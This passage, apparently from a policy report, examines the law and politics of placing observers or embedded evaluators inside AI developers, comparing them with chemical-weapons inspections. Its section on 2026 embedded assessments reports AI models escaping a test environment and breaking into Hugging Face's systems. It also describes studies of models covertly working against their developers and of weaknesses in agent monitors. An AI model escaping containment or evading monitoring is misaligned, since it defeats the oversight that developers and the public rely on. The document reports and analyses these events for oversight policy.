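A warrant for continuous observers would be harder to defend. Warrants under the 1998 Act state the latest time by which the inspection must end, but a resident observer would stay indefinitely. A judge could issue a new warrant every month, but after many renewals it would be hard to call the arrangement an inspection. The scope would also be a problem, because letting an observer read all of a company's code and internal messages would come close to a general warrant, which lets officials search wherever they like for whatever they might find. The framers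 of the Fourth Amendment particularly wanted to prevent such warrants.

Courts allow some inspections without a warrant in industries with a long history of close regulation. By 2015 the Supreme Court had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. AI development has no comparable history, although Congress could start one by licensing it.

### Trade secrets as property

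The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays the owner. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court decided that this protection covers trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency confidential data to register pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data when approving competitors' products. The court held that the agency had to pay for using data submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality.

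*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026) says that courts have had few chances to apply this ruling. *Philip Morris v. Reilly* is the only case in which a court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. The statute, a Massachusetts law, made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. One judge in the majority thought that publishing a secret destroys it completely, which would make the law a taking without further analysis. The other also found a taking, but did so by weighing the lost value, the companies' reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

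Under either approach, an observer who reads a training method and tells nobody has not destroyed the secret, so the company might have no claim until the method leaked. If the observer is an official of a rival state, the company could reply that it was trying to keep the method from exactly such officials, and that the secret loses much of its value as soon as one of them sees it. This argument is probably stronger against a Chinese government observer than against an employee of an international body who has signed a secrecy agreement.

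Musser advises regulators to give companies a way to claim compensation. The Massachusetts law did not provide one, whereas the pesticide law in the Monsanto case sent disputes to arbitration, and the Supreme Court accepted that arrangement. Compensation clauses therefore protect inspections as well as companies, because a court has less reason to block a visit if the owner can recover the loss later.

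AI developers are likely to bring more of these cases. Musser notes that trade secret law is often their only protection, since model weights have no human author to hold a copyright and many improvements are too abstract to patent. Elon Musk's xAI has already sued California over a 2024 law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The Institute for Law & AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries.

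In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land, the judge accepted that xAI had the right to sue but found its claim too abstract, because the company had not shown that such general disclosures would reveal any trade secret. On 18 November, xAI asked a federal appeals court to reverse the ruling, and the court had published no decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

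A win for California would not settle whether the government could impose observers. The state asks companies for a summary, but an observer would read a company's code, so the company could easily name specific secrets at risk. However, California publishes what it collects, while observers would have to keep what they see confidential.

xAI also argues that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief supporting California, which argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that put accurate information about products in front of the public. A confidential declaration to a foreign government would not inform American consumers, so the supporters of an observer statute would need a different justification, most likely national security.

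### A desk in the building

Placing observers on a company's premises raises a separate property question. California once let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, to talk to workers. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking, even though the visits were temporary, because the state had given outsiders a right to enter private land. The owners did not have to show that they had lost money.

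An observer with a permanent desk at an AI developer would be there longer than the organisers were. The court made exceptions for isolated trespasses, for searches that were already lawful, and for access that the government requires in exchange for a benefit such as a licence. A short inspection under a warrant fits the exception for lawful searches fairly well. A resident observer probably does not, so the government would have to pay the company or make access a condition of a licence.

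*Cedar Point* would not prohibit observers, but it would require the government to compensate the company for their access. The compensation might be small, because courts base it on what the owner has lost rather than what the visitor has gained, and a desk and some escorts' time cost little by the standards of an AI company. The company would argue that it had also lost its privacy from a competitor's government, which is much harder to price.

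### Who pays for a leak

The 1998 Act protects companies better than the treaty does. If an OPCW inspector leaks a company's secret, the company can sue the United States for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, and the government cannot plead immunity. The company must first give a year's notice, during which the State Department looks for a diplomatic remedy.

The rules on evidence favour the company. It has to present a plausible case that someone from the OPCW disclosed or took its information without permission, and the government must then disprove it. This helps a company that cannot trace what an inspector remembered. The court also considers whether the same technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. That might be useful evidence in chemistry, but AI developers often arrive at similar methods within months of each other, so a rival's sudden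 improvement would prove much less.

The government can then try to recover its money. It may sue a foreign state whose citizen leaked the secret on that state's orders. If the United States has had to pay, the inspector and any foreign firm that knowingly encouraged the leak face at least ten years of sanctions, including frozen assets and a ban on loans from American banks. The United States must also deny visas to former OPCW staff who caused such a loss, and to their spouses and young children. A foreign government that knowingly helped faces at least five years of sanctions, but the President can waive these to protect national security.

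That waiver would probably matter in an AI agreement. If a Chinese observer passed an American developer's method to a Chinese company, sanctions on China might end the agreement and with it American observers' access to Chinese developers. A President who valued that access would have a good reason to waive the sanctions, and American taxpayers would bear the loss. The compensation clause would also need new wording, because it covers leaks by American officials and OPCW staff but does not mention observers sent by a rival government.

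Shareholders might not recover their losses either. Compensation goes to the company, possibly years after the leak, so an investor who sold when the share price fell would get none of it.

### Directors and shareholders

Directors may not knowingly break the law to increase profits, so shareholders could hardly sue them for obeying a statute that requires them to admit observers. Shareholders could still complain that the directors had been careless, for example by failing to identify trade secrets or to ask for a facility agreement.

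Directors take a greater legal risk by admitting observers voluntarily than by doing so because the law requires it. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, usually defer to directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it. The directors of an ordinary company would still need to explain how the decision served its shareholders. They might say that admitting observers would prevent harsher regulation, or that it would reduce the risk of a war between nuclear powers, which would hurt the company's business.

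Public benefit corporations have more freedom. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, says that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who thought observers would make a dangerous race less likely could cite that purpose to justify admitting them. But the company's status does not require them to do so, and they could instead conclude that humanity would be better off if Anthropic kept its secrets.

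Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public benefit status could lead some investors to discount Anthropic's shares. Investors also have little say in the company's decisions. A trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of its directors, and a single share held by a company of Anthropic's founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other questions, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined.

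*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks, and lists a dispute with the Pentagon and possible nationalisation among the political ones. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's safety views could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the prospectus said government actions could reduce the company's revenue and damage its reputation. A duty to admit foreign observers would be a more specific risk than any of these. Investors would want to know which secrets the observers could see and whether the government would compensate the company for a leak.

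### Inside information

Observers would also learn information that investors would pay for. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, after raising a record $81.3 billion, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). An observer at either company might know before investors did that a large training run had failed or that a new model was much better than expected. Even an observer who saw only chip counts and electricity use might notice that a run had stopped early.

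Anthropic hoped for a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If news of a failed training run cut that by 5 percent, shareholders would lose about $70 billion, and someone with inside information could make a fortune by betting on the fall. OPCW inspectors have had similar opportunities to profit at publicly traded chemical companies, but a visit to a single solvent plant seldom reveals anything that would affect the company's share price.

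American law already forbids people to trade on confidential information that someone has entrusted to them. An observer with diplomatic immunity could ignore this law unless the sending state waived that immunity. The sending state could also use its observers' reports to trade shares in AI companies through an investment fund, even if the observers themselves never traded. An agreement could ban observers and their families from trading in AI companies, and require governments to keep observers' reports away from their investment funds, but a rival would find it hard to verify compliance with the second rule.

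Secrecy rules could also conflict with the company's duties to its investors. If the agreement makes observers' report of a serious violation confidential and the news comes out later, shareholders may sue the company for hiding a material fact. Listed companies normally have four business days to report a cyberattack once they decide it is material, but an observer memorizing a secret and leaving with it would probably not count as a cyberattack. The agreement would have to say when a company may tell investors about inspections.

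### Statute, contract, licence or ownership

The government could bind a company in at least four ways, but a method that gives it more control does not necessarily make the government's promise to another state more reliable.

| Option | How firmly it binds the company | How firmly it binds the state |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Firmly: courts can order entry and punish obstruction | Moderately: Congress can repeal it, and the President may keep a right of refusal |
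| Contract | Weakly: it covers only companies that want the work, for as long as they want it | Weakly: officials can renegotiate or end it |
| Licence condition | Firmly, if the company cannot operate without the licence | Moderately at best: an agency may be able to change the condition |
| Public ownership | Most firmly: the government chooses the directors | Weakly: the government controls both the company and the observers' access |

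The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government cannot always rely on contracts to bind a company. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private production, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). The government later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court ruled in August that the label was retaliation, but an appeals panel upheld it in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider. A company willing to fight the Pentagon over contract terms might also refuse a clause about foreign observers.

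The Defense Production Act is a poor substitute for an observer statute. One of its main powers, as the Institute for Law & AI explains, is to put the government's orders ahead of other customers'. That is very different from requiring a company to let a foreign official read its code. The institute also stresses that although the Act reaches AI, not every demand the government makes under it is lawful.

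A licence would be stronger. American nuclear power plants, which have resident inspectors, cannot operate without one. Congress would first have to create a licence for training large AI models, and companies could argue that it may not make them give up a constitutional right in exchange. Under the 1998 Act, the government cannot make a company waive any constitutional right for the purposes of the chemical weapons treaty as a condition of a contract or other benefit. AI companies would probably ask for the same protection. If they got it, the government would largely be unable to use either a licence or a contract to bind them.

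Public ownership would remove the need for the company's consent. Porcaro (2026) suggests in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the government could seize only the two classes of shares that control Anthropic. These carry no right to profits, so a court might set the price far below $1.4 trillion. Porcaro admits that the approach would be novel, that shareholders would sue and that engineers might leave. A President who acted without Congress might also lose in court.

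Even if the seizure succeeded, a rival state might feel less safe. The American government would directly control some of the most capable AI in the world, which is roughly what the rival had feared. The company's secrets would become state secrets, so the President would find it easier to refuse inspections on national security grounds. No private owner would be left to object, or to tell anyone, if the government ordered the company to break the agreement.

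A statute gives observers an enforceable right of access while leaving the company in private hands. A later Congress could repeal the statute, even if the Senate had approved the underlying treaty by the required two-thirds majority. But Congress would have to vote on the repeal in public, so the rival would at least have warning, whereas it might never learn that an official had quietly changed a contract.

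## Whether companies will consent

Even a government that can force its way into a company benefits from the company's consent. A willing company prepares its records and identifies its secrets in time for the inspection. Without consent, the company sues, lobbies against the treaty and disputes access to every room. American chemical manufacturers supported inspections of their own plants, but American drug companies opposed a similar plan for biological weapons a few years later. AI developers began admitting outside evaluators in 2026, but only ones they had chosen.

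### Why chemical manufacturers agreed

American manufacturers backed a ban on chemical weapons from 1978, almost twenty years before the CWC took effect. Their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a formal policy of support in 1987. Two years later, industry representatives met officials from more than 60 countries at a conference in Canberra and promised to work with governments towards a treaty. In 1991 the American industry asked negotiators to have the treaty cover more plants.

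Chemical companies had little to lose from the ban on chemical weapons itself. American chemical weapons came mostly from government-owned plants, and companies could still sell pesticides, plastics and solvents under the treaty.

Chemical companies also had a reputation to repair. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Iraq used mustard agent and nerve agents against Iranians and Kurds in the same decade, and some ingredients came from Western firms. In 1989 Alcolac, a company in Baltimore, pleaded guilty to an export offence involving thiodiglycol bound for Iran. An honest manufacturer could use an inspection report as evidence that it was different from Alcolac, which it could not easily prove on its own.

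Chemical companies gained influence over the rules by supporting the treaty early. Their experts advised American negotiators, and firms such as Monsanto opened plants for trial inspections. This let them argue for protection of trade secrets while governments were still drafting. A company that had opposed the treaty might have faced the same inspections with weaker confidentiality rules.

The chemical industry worried about inspections, but it asked for wider coverage because that would have spread the burden. If inspectors visited only the makers of listed chemicals, those firms would bear costs and risks that competitors with equally adaptable equipment avoided. The final treaty covers many of those competitors as "other chemical production facilities".

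By the time the US Senate debated the treaty in 1997, staying out could also cost American companies money. The CWC restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. Chemical companies in the 1992 survey of trade secret theft reported an average loss of about $14 million per incident, so inspectors would have had to cause more than 40 such thefts a year to match the lost sales. Profit is a fairer measure of the loss, and if a tenth of the sales were profit, about four thefts a year would have matched it. Both dollar figures are rough, and the association wanted the Senate to approve the treaty.

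The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds it needed. Opponents had warned that inspections would burden American businesses and expose their secrets. Supporters could reply that the chemical industry, which would face most of the inspections, wanted the treaty.

### Why drug companies refused

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate. In 1995 negotiators in Geneva began work on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), which represents large drug companies, opposed routine visits to its members but was more willing to accept investigations of specific accusations.

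The companies worried mainly about theft. A drug maker may spend years developing a strain of microbe that produces a medicine efficiently, and a visitor who left with a few living cells could grow an unlimited supply. A strain is more like a model's weights than a chemical recipe, because the thief gets the finished product instead of instructions for making it.

They also doubted that visits would catch anyone. A cheat could grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a single vial, use or hide it, and sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrived. Material balances would help little because microbes multiply. The tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, so inspectors might just as easily accuse an innocent company.

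Drug companies also didn't have the chemical industry's reputation problem. Few people suspected them of making germ weapons, and a visit from weapons inspectors might have created that suspicion. Safety regulators already inspected their plants, but patients and investors understood why.

Several governments tested the idea in the 1990s. Britain and Australia each held practice inspections at biological plants, as did Canada and the Netherlands together, and Britain and Brazil ran a practice visit to a vaccine plant in 1996. The organisers generally reported that managed access could protect commercial secrets. A sceptical company could object that these visitors, unlike the engineer at Luling, had not been trying to steal anything.

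The draft protocol met many of the industry's concerns. Its confidentiality rules resembled the OPCW's: they limited access to people who needed the information and required staff to keep it secret. During the random visits, the host country would largely decide what visitors saw, and the visitors would have no right to take samples. These limits made it harder to steal a strain, but they also strengthened the argument that visits would find nothing, so PhRMA could object to visits whether they were intrusive or limited.

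The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that it would not make compliance easier to verify and would endanger national security and, as companies had argued, confidential business information. Earlier in the talks, the Clinton administration had tried to limit visits, partly because of the industry's concerns.

But the drug companies probably did not cause the rejection on their own. The government wanted to protect its research on defences against germ weapons, and it feared that other states would use the protocol to attack export controls. Mahley also said that no changes to the text could fix the protocol's basic approach, so giving the companies everything they asked for would not have saved it. European countries also had large drug industries, and their governments supported the draft. The industry's opposition mattered mainly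 because it left the protocol with few powerful defenders in Washington, whereas the chemical companies had supported the CWC there.

### The promises of September 2026

AI companies had admitted outside evaluators on a small scale before they made any public promise. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two cases. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

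The Hugging Face incident frightened people inside the industry as well as outside it. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that they would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise the same day, and Elon Musk supported the idea.

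Public alarm had been growing that week because an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about human extinction. Ough suggests another motive, that evaluators might keep legislators away. But Amodei had asked governments to make his competitors admit evaluators too. In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which listed embedded evaluators among five principles for a law on advanced AI. This resembles the chemical industry's request of 1991. A company that has already accepted a burden has good reason to want its competitors to share it. It can also hope that a law it helped to write will be milder than one it opposed, so Ough could still be partly right.

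Within a week, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations had signed a letter setting conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to use several evaluation organisations that they do not own, that do no other significant business with them, and whose pay does not depend on the findings. The evaluators should control what they publish. They should have the same access as the company's own assessors, a route to the board and protection from retaliation, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

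OpenAI published its own principles four days later. It wanted assessors to be able to challenge its assumptions and reach independent conclusions. But companies would get time to fix problems before assessors made them public, and could ask for redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that a hacker could exploit, but it would be harder to justify for a broken promise.

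### The White House accord

On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that calls for technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, but *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes it as "morally binding" and mentions possible federal legislation later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) more critically sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, stay optimistic and "police yourselves".

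The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed to some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company should hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

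The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31, even if the auditor saw no records until the following summer.

### What the companies delivered

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had workspace and company equipment in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic could require redactions of some sensitive findings.

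Anthropic soon used that power when METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its main conclusions about risk in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could at least tell readers that the redactions existed and describe in general terms what they covered.

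The redactions matter for any agreement between states because METR was studying how far AI systems are already building their successors, and a worried rival would want to know the same thing. Anthropic showed the evidence only to six people it trusted. It could not restrict the evidence this way with a foreign observer, whose job would be to report to the government Anthropic most wants to keep it from.

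OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had chosen four organisations:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, would send six people for four months under "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They would look for signs that models covertly work against the company's intentions, and test whether its safeguards would notice.
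- METR would examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, would spend six weeks reviewing some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire would study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

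The published terms meet some of the conditions in the experts' letter and fall well short of others. Most of the details come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Condition in the letter | Terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Several organisations with different expertise | Four, each with its own subject |
| No pay that depends on the findings | Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing |
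| Evaluators control what they publish | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI may request redactions, and results about internal-only models stay unpublished |
| The same access as the company's own assessors | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more |
| A route to the board | Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives its unredacted findings |

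### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers all four organisations credible, but reaches the same conclusion about Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the stronger promise of 12 September.

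The limits on conversation drew particular criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee contacts Apollo's team without OpenAI's approval, the team must tell the company before any substantial conversation. That rule would probably deter employees who want to report a problem.

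Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to report the refusal. OPCW inspectors are freer, since a government cannot keep a relevant fact out of their preliminary findings.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. The November terms may be a cautious start to keeping the promise, or a way of replacing it with a smaller one. The access assessors receive in 2027 should help show which.

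Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the evaluation organisations share staff, board members and funders, and have close ties to AI companies and to charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Such ties do not prove that anyone softened a finding, and so few people have expertise in testing advanced models that they tend to know one another. But an evaluator who hopes to be invited back, or to work with the same funders again, may hesitate to be harsh. OPCW inspectors have less reason to worry about this, because a chemical company cannot decide whether they return.

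### What state law requires

Companies that abandoned every voluntary promise would still face some duties under state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such duty in any American state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The clause, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues,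 requires the developer itself to "retain a third party" to check its compliance with the law. Companies will thus have to accept auditors in Illinois, but they will still choose and hire them. None of the three laws creates a role for a foreign government or an international body.

### How much the AI pledges prove

AI companies showed in 2026 that they can admit outsiders quickly. Anthropic had evaluators at work about a month after its promise, whereas chemical manufacturers supported a ban for 19 years before the first OPCW inspector arrived. Some practical obstacles also proved manageable. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take off site, and temporarily barring them from working for competitors afterwards. The first three measures resemble OPCW practice, and a company that had used them with METR would have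 fewer new procedures to develop if foreign observers came later.

In this respect, the evaluators are like the American teams that tried out inspections at American chemical plants before the CWC existed. Monsanto let such a team into its Luling plant years before it had to admit foreign inspectors. But governments were then negotiating a treaty that would use the results, and no comparable treaty on AI is under negotiation.

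Companies have so far consented only to evaluators they can choose, restrict and send away. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee in advance, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention only a government can reject an inspector. A ban on joining a competitor restrains an American researcher who might want such a job, but it would not stop a foreign official from reporting to their government. Some researchers propose whole-lab inspectors, who would have at least as much access as the evaluators Amodei described and would answer to a rival government.

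Amodei's essays suggest how his company might react to that. He wants the United States to seek agreements with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he argues that slowing down should not cost the United States its lead. He also warns that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Someone with those views could accept Chinese observers who count chips in a data centre, especially if American observers did the same in China. A Chinese official reading Anthropic's research would be much harder to accept, since that could give away the American lead.

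AI developers also have more to lose from the restriction itself. The CWC banned a product that chemical companies did not sell, so they only had to worry about inspections and possible leaks. An agreement that limited training would restrict the product AI developers depend on, and observers would be there to enforce the limit. A developer might then oppose observers even if it were certain they would never leak anything.

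A limit that applied to everyone could still appeal to a developer. Training a new model costs a great deal, and a company may spend the money mainly because its competitors are doing so. If all of them had to slow down, each could earn more from its existing models, and observers at competitors' offices would protect it from competitors who cheat. This argument is strongest if the agreement covers every serious competitor, including those in China, and weakest for a company that expects to win the race. A company that is behind also has a reason to support limits that would hold back the leader.

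AI developers do not yet face anything like the CWC's trade restrictions. States could create a similar penalty by refusing to sell advanced chips to companies in countries that stayed out of an agreement. This would put pressure on countries that import their chips, but much less on American developers, because American firms design most of the chips they use. Restricting access to customers might work better. If a large group of countries bought only from companies that admitted observers, a developer that sells worldwide would lose business by refusing them.

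The drug companies' refusal is probably the better guide if an agreement lets observers near model weights or research, because a visitor could carry away something as valuable as a living strain. The chemical companies' consent is more relevant if observers see only hardware. Even then, the chemical companies' experience suggests that governments should bring AI companies into the negotiations early, cover their competitors, and make it expensive to stay out.

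## Whether limited access would reassure a rival state

If an AI company admitted observers who saw only part of its work, the state that sent them would still have to decide how much to rely on their reports. Two studies of arms control help explain when limited inspections satisfy a rival, and the OPCW's record gives some idea of how much such inspections would detect.

### Revealing enough but not too much

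In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) describe a state that might secretly arm and a rival that wants to check that it has not. They argue that inspections must reveal enough that the first state could not expect to cheat unnoticed, but so little else that the rival would rather keep the agreement than use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces.

If access were measured on a scale from 0 to 100, inspectors might need a level of 40 to catch cheating, while the host might be safe up to 60. The two states could then agree on any level in between. If inspectors needed 70, no level would satisfy both sides, and the states would go on arming even though an agreement would leave both better off. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, states without the trade-off could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was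 to cheat, because the host could allow full access without harming its security.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so an inspector who interviewed its staff might learn how to get past his guards. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials could not tell that Iraq was protecting Saddam's security arrangements. They took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A rival state might make a similar mistake if an AI company kept observers out of a room.

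The 1987 missile treaty is a more hopeful case. The United States first proposed inspecting almost any missile site at any time, then decided it could not give Soviet inspectors the same access. It later proposed intrusive inspections at a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type but not how the permitted missiles worked. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations. Both governments decided the remaining risk was tolerable and signed a treaty with limited inspections.

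The trade-off between reassuring a rival and protecting secrets is worst when the banned item is small, quick to make and similar to civilian products, and when other secrets are kept nearby. A thiodiglycol plant's other secrets are mostly commercial, so a leak would hurt the company but hardly change the military balance. An AI developer's secrets include methods for training better models, which could help a rival catch up or pull ahead. The host state could therefore safely allow less access than it could at a chemical plant, but the rival would need more to be reassured because it has more to fear from a violation.

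Some features of AI companies make the trade-off less severe. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian firms in countries with a free press, where outsiders already know a lot, than at military plants in secretive countries. The leading American developers are civilian firms, though several work for the Pentagon. A state that is behind may also have secrets to protect. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were.

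### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask in *Dual Use Deception* which technologies create this problem. They sort 24 weapons technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian versions, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. If the two versions look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is widely used, they will also see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

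| | Few military uses | Many military uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or tightly limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | Nuclear material and chemicals: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and, since 1970, satellites: almost no agreements |

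Chemicals are in the lower left because the same equipment can make pesticides or weapons, but armies give chemical weapons to specialised units with narrow tasks. An inspector at a solvent plant therefore learns little about the rest of the country's armed forces. The whole civilian economy depends on chemicals, however, and Vaynman and Volpe note that this led the industry to press for protection of its trade secrets.

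They expect AI to fall in the lower right, which they call the "dead zone". Only the inner workings of an AI system may show whether it has a military purpose, and armies and companies are both likely to use AI for almost everything. They suggest that states might do better to agree on rules for using AI than on which systems each may have. They concede that other states could then respond to a violation only after it had done damage, which would not help a state that feared a single decisive attack.

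This forecast is less certain than the table might suggest. AI was not among the 24 technologies, and only five of those were in the dead zone, at least in recent decades. A technology's place in the table can also change. In the early 1960s, American analysts struggled to tell Soviet long-range missiles from space rockets. By the early 1970s, they could easily tell them apart because the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger.

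An agreement can also restrict military and civilian uses alike, so that inspectors don't have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have spared inspectors from distinguishing army trucks from civilian ones. Such a ban would have done enormous harm to the civilian economy. A limit on every training run above a certain size would likewise spare inspectors from judging what each run is for, and it would do less harm, though it would also stop a company from training a very large medical model.

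### The odds of catching a chemical company

The OPCW (2025) budgeted for 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, and allocated 33.2 million of its 82.9 million euros for 2026 to verification. The Indian delegation, in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, welcomed the budget but urged the organisation to carry out all 241 inspections in 2027, arguing that this would only restore the yearly number from before the COVID-19 pandemic. Funding is a constant difficulty, and the budget decision called on 32 member states to pay overdue contributions.

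British figures give a rough idea of a single company's chance of being inspected. In 2025, 66 organisations declared that they had made unlisted organic chemicals, and the OPCW inspected three such sites, or about one for every 22 organisations, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The year was fairly typical. In the ten years to 2025, the OPCW made an average of four of these inspections a year, and an average of 77 organisations a year sent declarations.

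The true chance of an inspection could be higher or lower than 4.5 percent. Some plants must declare at 30 tonnes a year, but the threshold for inspection is 200 tonnes, so not every declared site can be inspected, and those that can are more likely to be visited. However, one organisation may have several sites, which would make a visit to any one of them less likely.

Suppose a company breaks the rules every year. If *p* is the yearly chance of an inspection, *q* is the chance that inspectors notice the violation when they come, and *n* is the number of years, the chance of catching the company is:

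1 − (1 − *pq*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With a 4.5 percent chance of inspection, an assumed 50 percent chance of noticing and ten years, this gives:

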